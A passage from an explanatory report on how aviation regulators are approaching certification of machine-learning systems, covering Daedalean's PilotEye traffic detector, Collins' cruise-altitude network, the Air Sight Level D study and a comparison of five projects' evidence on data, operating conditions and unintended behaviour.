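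The second project, which used traffic detection as its example, produced a real case of unintended behaviour. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a tall pylon that is roughly triangular, like a cone. The report gives this as an example of what explainability methods can identify, at least after someone has noticed the false detection. Ruling out traffic cones because they don't fly would not fix the cause, and the network might still mistake a tent or a steep roof for a helicopter.

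The FAA also held a rehearsal with Daedalean. Daedalean says the main outcome was a 140-page FAA report in 2022 on landing guidance for small aircraft. The partners flew the system. They wanted to know whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's intent for its future certification policy, and they assessed the camera as a backup to other navigation systems, which they considered a low-risk first use.

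### The traffic detector under review

Daedalean's first product to go through certification was a traffic detector, not a landing system. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. The brief doesn't name the system, but it is almost certainly PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics company Avidyne.

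PilotEye has three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side (AIN, 2022). Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an already certified aircraft type, and arranged for EASA to assess the system at the same time. A helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, followed. Both are meant to meet Level C (AIN, 2025).

The system only looks for hazards and alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. According to *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the American Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), these hazards include gliders, birds and parachutes. The system supplements existing traffic equipment, which can't detect a glider that doesn't transmit its position.

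Aerospace Testing International gives a detection range of two miles for a Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, and a few hundred yards for a small drone. Two aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each would cover two miles in 26 seconds. At 120 knots, an aircraft would reach a hovering drone 300 yards away in less than five seconds, so the warning would be of little use. The Cessna would also be hard to detect in an image from two miles away, because its 11-metre wingspan would be about seven pixels wide in the hypothetical camera used for the runway examples, which has a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

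### What EASA asked for

EASA handles novel features through special conditions, which add requirements where the existing specifications fall short. On 19 April 2022, it issued one called *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* under the specifications for small aeroplanes, because applicants in recent certification projects had proposed to include a neural network. The condition doesn't name the applicants, but Daedalean dates an FAA issue paper and an EASA review item for its PilotEye project to the same month, so PilotEye was probably one of those projects.

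The three-page condition requires the applicant to comply with every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's concept paper, which covered only Level 1 systems, so the guidance is binding on that project. EASA says it set the condition because the existing specifications don't adequately cover explainability and ethics. It doesn't cite data or training, which fits Vidot and colleagues' view that the general safety requirement can stay as it is. The condition doesn't include a means of compliance, so each applicant still has to agree with EASA on how to meet the objectives.

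EASA says it is already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, and Soudain mentioned an update to those for large aeroplanes. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that several aircraft and equipment makers have made initial applications, but do not name them.

### Has anyone approved it?

The expected certification date has moved several times. Daedalean's original target was 2023. In *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, Warwick reported that the company expected early 2025. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois quoted Soudain as expecting a first Level 1 certification during 2025. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, then told Alex Scerri in an interview that he was aiming for the end of the year. Soudain later forecast early 2026.

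The last detailed progress report is from 2025. By then, both regulators had sent delegations to Daedalean's offices for week-long visits, and the project had passed two of four audits. AOPA reported that the third was starting that summer, and that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. In conventional software projects, the four audits cover the plans, the development work, the verification and the finished product. If this project follows the same order, the authorities had accepted how Daedalean planned and developed the detector but had not finished reviewing its verification, which would contain most of the evidence on unintended behaviour.

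Destinus (2026), a maker of military drones and missiles, then bought Daedalean. It announced in January that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs and that Gouverneur would oversee its military programmes. The announcement describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" in its closing company profile but names no certificate, authority or aircraft, so it is poor evidence of an approval. It also says that work on civil aviation will continue. The silence since then might be due to a change of priorities or a slow audit.

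In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reported that EASA had approved a system on Embraer's E2 jets that warns the crew when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. The report doesn't identify the system as machine learning, and ordinary software can predict an overrun from the aircraft's speed, height and position. The approval could be mistaken for the first of an AI system because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that the first AI application might be a runway overrun warning.

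### What 1,200 flight hours would show

Little of the evidence for the traffic detector is public. Daedalean collects its data on flights over different regions, and SourceHere, which describes the helicopter version, mentions more than 1,200 hours of flight testing and extensive simulation. If those hours were representative of normal operation and passed without a failure, they would support a failure rate below one in 400 hours by the 3/p rule. A major failure condition, the worst that Level C covers, may occur at most once in 100,000 hours, so the team would need 250 times as much flying to show that directly.

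The detector may not have to be that reliable. A missed aircraft is dangerous only if it is on a collision course, the pilot doesn't see it and no other equipment gives a warning. The safety case probably depends heavily on this argument, which is reasonable if pilots keep looking out but weaker if they come to trust the detector and look out less. Haze that hides a glider from the camera may also hide it from the pilot, so both can miss it. AOPA reports that the detector tolerates some dirt, fog and rain but gets worse as visibility falls, and that Daedalean is working on adding sensors such as infrared cameras.

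### An agreed method for cruise altitudes

Collins Aerospace started with a much less ambitious function, Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. The function is Level D because the pilot can always ignore the suggestion.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe what the company gave the FAA. It submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

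- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD
- the datasets, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, the FAA's document for questions that its published rules don't settle. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger program did not reduce the rigour required of the network.

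Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project shows machine learning can be certified under existing processes. That goes slightly beyond their evidence, which shows that a method was agreed but not that a product was approved. The project has still produced the most concrete result in the United States.

The function also suits the FAA's way of assessing models. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard's emphasis on the development process, and would rather evaluate the model that goes on board. It wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics, including the expected error, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Such requirements are easy to write for cruise altitudes. For example, an applicant could require that a 1% change in the aircraft's weight not move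 the suggested altitude by more than 1,000 feet. The valid inputs are presumably ranges of numbers, and the old algorithm can supply the right answer for any of them, as the lookup table does for ACAS Xu. A runway camera's valid inputs can't be defined as simple ranges, and it has no older algorithm to supply the right answers.

### Level D on paper

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argued for Level D in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, but their workflow is an argument about the standard and isn't based on an approval. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) build on it in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*. They similarly assume that the model stays fixed after training and that the conventional parts of the system can meet DO-178C without changes.

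An example system called Air Sight uses the object detector YOLOv8 to identify military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. Automated checks and human reviewers score each activity out of 100, and the final score is a weighted average.

| Process | Score | Weight | Lowest-scoring activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% | integration documents, 70 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% | dataset certification, 84.8 |
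| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% | audits and reviews, 50 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% | change management, 58 |
| **Final score** | **74.7** | | |

Sridhar and colleagues call the average score of 74.7 "moderate assurance" and conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D. But quality assurance scored below 60, which their scale classes as insufficient. Even if it had scored zero, the average would have been 64.2, or "limited assurance". Under DO-178C, good test results can't make up for an objective that the applicant has failed to meet.

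The gaps they report are more useful than the total. Some images have no record of the lighting or weather, so nobody can check whether the dataset covers those conditions. Operators had trouble interpreting the model's decisions in fast-changing situations. The labels drifted when the system encountered vehicles or conditions that the dataset lacked. There was also no structured process for updating the model after certification.

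Sridhar and colleagues also added random noise to the validation images. The detector then found 75% of the objects, and 79% of its detections were correct. They call the loss of performance minimal, but give no scores on the clean images for comparison. They allow the model's predictions to change by up to 30% before requiring recertification, a limit that does not come from DO-178C.

Air Sight also shows that an assurance level leaves out the harm a wrong identification can do on the ground. Mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one could have serious consequences there, but it hardly affects the aircraft or the people on board. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the output could influence tactical decisions, but their score has no separate item for that influence.

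### Boeing, Airbus and the rest

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* includes as examples an automatic taxiing system, which EASA studied with Boeing, and Daedalean's landing guidance. EASA calls both demonstrators and says it has only partially applied its guidance to them. Collins Aerospace's taxiing demonstration, the proofs about Boeing's landing network, and Airbus's work with ONERA on runway detection were also research.

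Airbus, Boeing or Thales may be among the applicants that Bezzecchi and colleagues do not name, but no evidence from such an application by any of them seems to be public. New prototypes keep appearing. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the finalists in a competition for AI systems at EASA's conference in September 2026 included a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare their options. The audience voted for the winners, so winning is not equivalent to passing an audit.

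### What the projects showed and what they avoided

The table compares five cases, including the runway detector that Xwing's engineers measured against a failure limit. A dash means there is no known public evidence.

| | Landing guidance (CoDANN) | Traffic detection (PilotEye) | Cruise altitude (Collins) | Vehicle detection (Air Sight) | Runway detection (Xwing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | guides the approach | alerts the pilot to traffic | suggests an altitude | identifies vehicles for the crew | locates the runway for a landing system |
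| DAL | a subject of the study | C | D | D | C |
| Data | a process for managing data | flights over different regions | datasets and preparation, described to the FAA | scores of 80 and 84.8, with gaps in the records | 64 real flights, split by landing |
| Operating conditions | an example in EASA's guidance | known decline in poor visibility | an ODD, described to the FAA | lighting and weather partly unrecorded | known runways, two parameters in simulation |
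| Unintended behaviour | monitoring and explanations, studied in general | — | tests against requirements | noise test | simulated search for failures |
| Fallback | monitoring and output filters | pilot's lookout, other traffic equipment | pilot's judgement | human oversight | other navigation aids and output checks |
| Outcome | research reports | two of four audits passed in 2025, no known approval | means of compliance agreed with the FAA | score of 74.7 from its own researchers | estimated failure rate 58 times the limit |

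Collins probably came closest to meeting the data challenge with evidence, because it chose a function whose right answers an algorithm could already calculate. This also made the operating conditions easier to define. The camera projects have collected many images, but none has publicly demonstrated that its images cover the whole ODD. They mostly dealt with difficult conditions by narrowing their claims. Xwing suggested using its detector only within two miles of the runway, and Daedalean offers its detector to supplement the pilot's own lookout.

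None of the five projects has published strong evidence that its network is free of unintended behaviour. The two furthest along with the authorities limited the effects of such behaviour by giving the network no control over the aircraft. This is a legitimate way to certify a first product, but it works only while the function stays limited. Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye will eventually connect to an autopilot to help avoid collisions. If the network then mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, the aircraft might turn to avoid it, whereas without that connection the mistake would only distract the pilot for a moment.
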